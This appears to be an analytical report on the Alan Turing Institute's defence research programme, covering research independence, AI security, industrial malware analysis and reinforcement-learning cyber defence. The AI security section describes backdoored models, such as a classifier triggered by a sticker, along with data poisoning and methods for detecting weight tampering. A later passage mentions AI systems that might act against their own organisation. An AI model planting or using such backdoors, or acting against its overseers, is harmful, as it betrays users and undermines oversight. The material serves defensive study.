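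No public document defines the boundary between CETaS and AIDA, but CETaS has the broader remit. It covers emerging technology and security in general, and its work has reached intelligence analysts, universities and police forces. AIDA covers AI for defence, and its main audience is the Ministry of Defence, the armed forces and NATO. CETaS kept its wider role after the change. In April 2026 it published a study of 15 possible approaches to future AI and urged the government to create a standing team to assess them (Think Digital Partners, *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race*, 2026).

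AIDA also seems to work more closely with its customers. In July 2026, the Alan Turing Institute (2026) advertised for a deputy lead whose duties would include advice to policymakers, public reports and closed-door events. The deputy would mentor researchers "in line with Defence's feedback and requirements" and help ensure the work met defence partners' quality standards. Applicants needed a record of winning research money from government funders, and the job included improving AIDA's "financial sustainability".

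### How independent the research can be

GCHQ helped to commission the 2024 report, and its director called it "groundbreaking" in the foreword. The government still described CETaS as "independent" when it announced the report, and Babuta used the same word. One of the four authors, Amy Harland, was a Foreign Office diplomat with a visiting fellowship at CETaS. The acknowledgements list several people by first name only, as is common with serving intelligence staff, and credit one of them with "contributions and insights throughout the research".

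CETaS needs much of this closeness to get access to officials. Few outside academics could persuade 16 senior national security officials to work through an invented crisis, and the study would have been far less useful without those officials. CETaS also criticised its partners. Hughes and colleagues wrote that government had no agreed minimum technical standards for its AI systems, and Karner and colleagues were blunt about the armed forces' shortages.

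But those criticisms concern how well government uses AI, and none of the three studies covers whether an agency should use AI for a particular purpose at all. CETaS depends on agencies for commissions and interviews, so it has little incentive to raise that question. The 2025 report also recommended larger roles for the NPSA, which is part of MI5, and the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ. Both parent agencies are partners of the defence programme, and MI5's partnership was not public for its first five years. The two bodies are obvious choices for those roles, so the recommendations are not evidence of bias.

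General searches turn up only one published safeguard, a disclaimer in the 2024 report that all views are the authors' own and do not necessarily represent those of the Turing or any other organisation. The disclaimer makes clear who is responsible for the views, but it does not protect the authors from pressure. CETaS may have stronger rules, but searches find no published policy on whether a commissioning agency can change a draft or stop its publication, and no register of studies that agencies paid for but kept private.

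I would therefore trust CETaS most on how officials work and what they find difficult, where its access is an advantage, and less on whether the agencies should expand their use of AI. I would be even more cautious about AIDA, whose researchers are expected to follow defence's requirements and raise money from government. Both centres could easily state in each report who chose the question, who saw the draft and who could block publication.

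## What the programme researches

The defence programme's public technical research mainly covers protecting AI models from attack, defending the computers that run infrastructure, and helping intelligence analysts decide what to read. The Turing has published many questions about AI security but few answers to them. The infrastructure work is the easiest to judge because the researchers publish experiments and some of their code.

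### AI security

The Alan Turing Institute's 2024 call for proposals covered five areas:

- Model security concerns a model's structure. One topic was how to stop attackers working backwards from a model's output to its input.
- Data security covers the information a model learns from and processes. Topics included privacy guarantees, and tests that recognise AI-generated data without knowing which model made it.
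- Learning security concerns training. The Turing asked whether developers could build safeguards into the learning algorithm itself instead of adding them afterwards.
- AI and cyber security covers models in everyday use. For example, a model compressed to fit on a phone or an industrial sensor may have different weaknesses from the original.
- Evaluations and safeguards covers tests of advanced models for hacking skills, and tests of the filters and monitoring that should prevent misuse.

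General searches turn up no scientific lead for this work, and the only contact in the call is a programme manager, Alaric Williams.

One of the harder problems is how to tell whether someone has altered a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its output. Suppose an attacker changes some of the weights in a drone's image classifier so that it labels any vehicle with a certain sticker as an ambulance. Ordinary accuracy tests would miss the change because the test pictures would not include the sticker. The Turing raised the problem in three of its five areas, asking whether defenders could detect tampering from a model's behaviour alone, from the mathematical shape of the trained model, or from patterns of changes in the model file.

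The difficulty depends on whether the defender has a trusted original. If so, the defender can calculate its checksum, a short number derived from the weights, and compare it with the checksum of the model in use. If the checksum is a simple sum, an attacker can easily keep it unchanged by raising one weight and lowering another by the same amount. The method in *RADAR* (2021) makes this harder by calculating each checksum from weights in scattered positions and masking them with a secret key.

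Sometimes the defender can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. *TamperNN* (2019) looks for tampering in this case by using inputs close to the boundaries between a classifier's categories. Changing the model's weights moves these boundaries, so such inputs may then get different answers. The defender can record the answers before deployment and check them again later.

A defender who downloads a model from a stranger has no original copy or earlier answers to compare it with. Four research teams worked on this problem in TrojAI, a US government programme, by analysing weights and trying to reconstruct the hidden triggers. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) concludes that the problem still needs research and that defenders need protection at every stage of the supply chain. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the whole field, includes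 a sealed hardware device, meant to prevent tampering, that would store the weights and do all the model's computing inside.

The Turing wanted theorists to lead its projects because it expected "analytical solutions" to have more strategic value than experiments. That makes sense for tampering, since a test that catches every known method may miss a new one, while a proof could cover both. The institute suggested topology, the mathematics of shape, as one of the tools. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (2025) applies topology to the internal activity of language models, using more than 62,000 normal and poisoned inputs, but no source connects the paper to the call.

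General searches find no paper or report that credits the call, so other researchers cannot learn from any successes or from the failed approaches that teams were asked to report.

In October 2025 the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published work with Anthropic and the Turing suggesting that data poisoning, or planting corrupted material in a model's training data, "may be easier than previously believed". The 2024 call had included the related question of how much corrupted material an attacker would need. AISI does not say whether Watson's programme did the Turing's share of the work.

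### Studying industrial malware with Smoke and Mirrors

When the Turing announced its infrastructure mission in October 2025, it also said it wanted to build an advantage in AI security, protective sensing and strategic threat assessment, according to National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute announces new programme to defend UK against cyber-attacks*. The Turing had published the mission's main tool five months earlier.

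The tool is for operational technology, the computers and networks that control physical equipment. Most office computers run one of a few operating systems, so one antivirus product can protect millions of them. A water company, though, may have controllers from several manufacturers, each with its own software and security settings. Many are old, and their designers never expected them to be on a network. The Alan Turing Institute's *Update May 2025* (2025) adds that operators often have no dedicated security staff, and that remote access has weakened the old defence of keeping equipment offline.

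Malware for these systems is hard to study because attackers usually write it for one particular site. An analyst who runs it on an ordinary computer may see nothing happen, because the controllers it targets are missing. The right controller costs hundreds of pounds and takes specialist knowledge to set up. Engineers can build a detailed software copy instead, but they need a new one for each type of device.

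Smoke and Mirrors creates imitation controllers when the malware looks for them. The Turing's Fata Morgana team designed it to work like this:

1. The analyst runs the suspicious file on an isolated computer.
2. When the malware searches the network for other devices, the tool replies from invented addresses, so that the network appears to contain industrial equipment.
3. When the malware sends a command, the tool identifies the protocol, meaning the language in which the equipment communicates.
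4. The tool then sends a reply. It can repeat the message back, look up a stored answer or have a language model write one.
5. The tool keeps a record of the exchange so that later replies fit earlier ones, and reports what the malware tried to do.

In Modbus, a common industrial protocol, the correct reply to some commands is an exact copy of the command, so repeating a message can be a valid response. The team aimed for an imitation just good enough to make the malware reveal its purpose.

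Vasilios Mavroudis (2025) announced in *Smoke and Mirrors*, a June post to a discussion group, that the code was open source. The public version is a demonstration, and the team shares the full code on request. The tool's website, the Alan Turing Institute's *Smoke and Mirrors*, lets anyone upload a file and shows a count of 28 processed samples. The version number shown there, v0.0.0a, indicates a very early release. General searches find no published test of how often the tool deceives malware or whether its reports match what the same malware does to real equipment.

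In May 2025 the tool recognised only the Modbus protocol. The website now also mentions S7, which Siemens controllers use, but that still leaves out many protocols. The tool covers only malware that reaches industrial equipment over the network from an ordinary computer, though the team says this is the main route.

*Network and Device Level Cyber Deception for Contested Environments* (2026), a paper on decoys for industrial networks, warns that language models may answer the same question differently each time, reply with suspicious timing or invent messages that break the protocol. Malware could check for any of these flaws and stay inactive if it found one. A wrong reply could also make the malware act in a way it never would in a real plant, and the analyst would then prepare for the wrong attack.

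The Fata Morgana team says it builds tools with "no offensive utility at all". This is slightly overstated, because a malware author could use the public code to test whether new malware can detect the imitation. But an attacker would gain much less from Smoke and Mirrors than from a tool that finds weaknesses in software.

The Turing is also setting up the Autonomous Cyber Defence Innovation and Research Lab to develop and test AI agents for both attack and defence. Greenberg reports in *Turing Institute Develops AI Cyber Tools to Defend Critical National Infrastructure* that the lab's benchmarks will use the same tasks and performance measures for different agents. General searches find no scores from the lab yet. Mavroudis, who co-leads the Turing's AI for Cyber Defence Research Centre, has promoted a separate benchmark, HonestCyberEval. It tests whether AI can exploit real software, because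 in his view the usual hacking puzzles "don't cut it anymore".

### An experiment with automated defenders

Much of the AI for Cyber Defence team's published work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to score as many points as possible. A defending agent might scan the network, restore an infected machine or set up a decoy. It has to make thousands of mistakes before it defends a network well, so it trains in a simulator.

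In *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) studied how researchers should award the points. Most simulators use "dense" rewards, which change the score at almost every step, for example by taking off one point for each infected machine and a little more for each costly repair. Dense rewards speed up learning, but researchers have to decide how to weigh infections against repairs, and a poor choice teaches the agent bad habits. "Sparse" rewards give points only in a few situations, such as when the whole network is clean.

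The researchers compared five rewards for training agents in Yawning Titan, a simple simulator from a Dstl programme, on networks of 2 to 50 machines connected in a line. The simulated attacker attacked on 90% of steps, and its attacks always succeeded. For each set-up, they trained 25 agents and tested each one in 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. They varied who moved first, and in one version the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row.

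Bates and colleagues also changed how they measured success, using the highest number of infected machines at any point in a step. Simulators usually count infected machines at the end of the step, which misses any infection that the defender removes during it.

| Reward | How the agent gains or loses points | Infected machines, average of all tests | Infected machines, 50-machine network, unpredictable order |
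| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse, positive and negative | +1 if no machine is infected, −1 if all are | 2.00 | 18.04 |
| Sparse, positive | +1 if no machine is infected | 2.69 | 26.98 |
| Dense | −1 for each infected machine | 6.29 | 32.39 |
| Dense, with action costs | −1 for each infected machine, plus penalties for actions | 6.21 or 7.63 | 31.44 |
| Sparse, negative | −1 if all machines are infected | 10.29 | 33.10 |

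One row has two averages because the paper's summary gives 6.21, while its breakdowns by network size and by turn order both average 7.63. The two best rewards are clearly ahead whichever figure is used. The purely negative reward did worst, probably because an agent gets no feedback until it has lost the entire network.

When the attacker always moved first on the 50-machine network, all 25 agents trained with each of the two best rewards reached the best possible score, while none of the agents trained with dense rewards did. But real attackers do not take turns, and when the order of moves was unpredictable, even the best reward left an average of 18 of the 50 machines infected.

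The results from MiniCAGE, a more realistic simulator with 13 machines, are more mixed than the paper's conclusion implies. Replacing the simulator's standard dense reward with the positive sparse reward cut the average number of infected machines only from 1.41 to 1.29. In the worst 5% of tests, the number rose from 2.02 to 3.11. The attacker also disrupted the key operational server more often, 0.28 times per episode instead of 0.03.

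Bates and colleagues still prefer the sparse agents because these agents kept most intrusions on ordinary users' machines, where attackers can do less harm. The attacker gained high-level access in the operational part of the network 0.33 times per episode, down from 8.12. But the operational server probably matters most to a power company, and a ninefold rise in disruption could outweigh the other gains.

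The NCSC and Dstl funded the experiment. *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2024), an earlier paper by the team, also acknowledges GCHQ's support.

The team acknowledges that simulators differ from real networks. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 25 experts from universities, industry and government. The participants warned about "magic" observations, such as a perfect list of infected machines, which a simulator can supply but real monitoring tools cannot. They also wanted simulators to include attackers that change strategy and actions that take a realistic amount of time. Dstl has had some success moving a trained agent from a simulator to a real system, but it took a lot of engineering.

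### Helping analysts choose what to read

AiTASHA, Richard Walters's project, is meant to recommend what analysts should read first and what they should collect next. Collecting more can cause delay or extra risk, so deciding what to collect means considering these as well as what would be interesting to know.

The University of Warwick announced the project in November 2025 as a £1 million grant (*New research consortium will use AI to support national security analysts*). The government's higher figure may include Dstl's share. The grant pays for four postdoctoral researchers, according to Cardiff University's *New research consortium will use AI to support and enhance intelligence analysis*.

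General searches found no description of the method, but Jim Smith, a statistician at Warwick, said the project would adapt predictive models built around the judgements of human experts. Statisticians often rank information in such models by how much it could change a decision. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a ship is carrying weapons. One unread report would leave that estimate at about 20% whatever it said, so the analyst can read it later. A satellite image has a one in five chance of raising the estimate to 80%, and would otherwise lower it to 5%. The image is much more useful, provided it arrives before the ship docks.

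The analyst would still read the material and make the assessment. The partners say the AI should "complement, rather than replace" analysts and be able to explain its recommendations. The project also includes research on ethics and on how people work with machines. Dstl had already published similar guidance, *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023). An earlier project on detecting narratives for the Turing's defence programme also aimed to direct analysts to the highest priorities while keeping them involved throughout, according to the University of Oxford's *Consortium led by Michael McMahon granted funding by Alan Turing Institute*.

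Analysts control the final assessment but still depend on the system's ranking. An analyst with ten thousand messages and time to read two hundred will never see one wrongly placed at the bottom of the list. Hughes and colleagues described a similar danger in their CETaS report. Analysts could guard against it by regularly reading a random sample of low-ranked material, which would also show how often the system misses something important. General searches find no results from AiTASHA yet, which is unsurprising halfway through a two-year project.

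### The overlap with Watson's own research

Watson's research record matches the cyber defence work best. He worked on automated defence, infrastructure and simulated users before the team published these papers. The workshop experts wanted simulated users because, without them, an agent may learn to stop attacks by blocking everybody's normal traffic. Watson has also worked on insider threats, and a newer paper, *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), applies lessons from vetting and managing staff to AI systems that might act against their own organisation. Sarah Mercer is a principal researcher in Watson's programme. Watson's biographies mention nothing like AiTASHA or the more mathematical topics in the 2024 call.

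Watson also co-wrote *Canaries and Whistles* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2023) and is listed last of its six authors. The Dstl-funded study simulated 18 drones that provide a communication network in a disaster. Every drone left the factory with hidden malware. The best possible score was 0, for delivering every message, and drones with no defence averaged −8,292.

Agents that learned from scratch did little better, at −7,618. The researchers then wrote a simple rule by hand. Each healthy drone keeps sending a signal, and if a drone's signal stops, its neighbours try to block that drone or take it back. This rule scored −1,578. A team of seven drones following the rule and eleven learning agents trained alongside them did slightly better, at −1,488.

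The paper does not explain what each author contributed, but it shows that Watson took part in the team's research on reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than a match between his biography and the research topics.

### How the research compares with AI in late 2026

In its 2024 call, the Turing described much of the work on AI-driven cyber attacks as "speculative" and said technical research on them would not be its main focus in the first year. The threat now looks much less speculative. In *Securing the age of AI*, an interview with the NCSC's technical director for AI security research, Powell cites the centre's assessment that AI will "almost certainly" help attackers exploit known weaknesses. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a "step-change in cyber capabilities" with Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, and AI companies have released stronger models since. AISI's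 *Cyber and Autonomous Systems* lists tests of whether such models can carry out long attacks on simulated networks.

Industrial systems may be harder targets. *ZionSiphon*, an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, examined malware aimed at Israeli desalination plants and judged it a poor attempt to write such code with a language model. The code was broken and showed little knowledge of industrial protocols. Dragos sells protection against these attacks, so it has no obvious reason to play them down, but it examined the sample in March 2026, and newer models could probably do better. If they make industrial malware easy to produce, analysts will have far more samples than they can test on real controllers, and a tool like Smoke and Mirrors will become more valuable.

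The future of the reinforcement learning work is less certain. The attackers in the 2026 experiment followed fixed strategies, while an attacker using a language model can change its plan when something fails. The workshop experts suggested adding such attackers to the simulators. The government is also exploring advanced general-purpose models for its own cyber defence, which could make specially trained agents unnecessary.

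Small agents have some advantages. The drone researchers trained theirs in about three and a half hours on one computer, and a plant could probably run a similar agent without an outside connection. Hicks, Bates and colleagues also argue that agents which learn only from experience do not inherit the human assumptions that attackers exploit, although in the drone study the human-written rule made most of the difference. General searches find no study by the Turing directly comparing its trained agents with a current language model defending the same network. The new lab's benchmarks would be well suited to that comparison.
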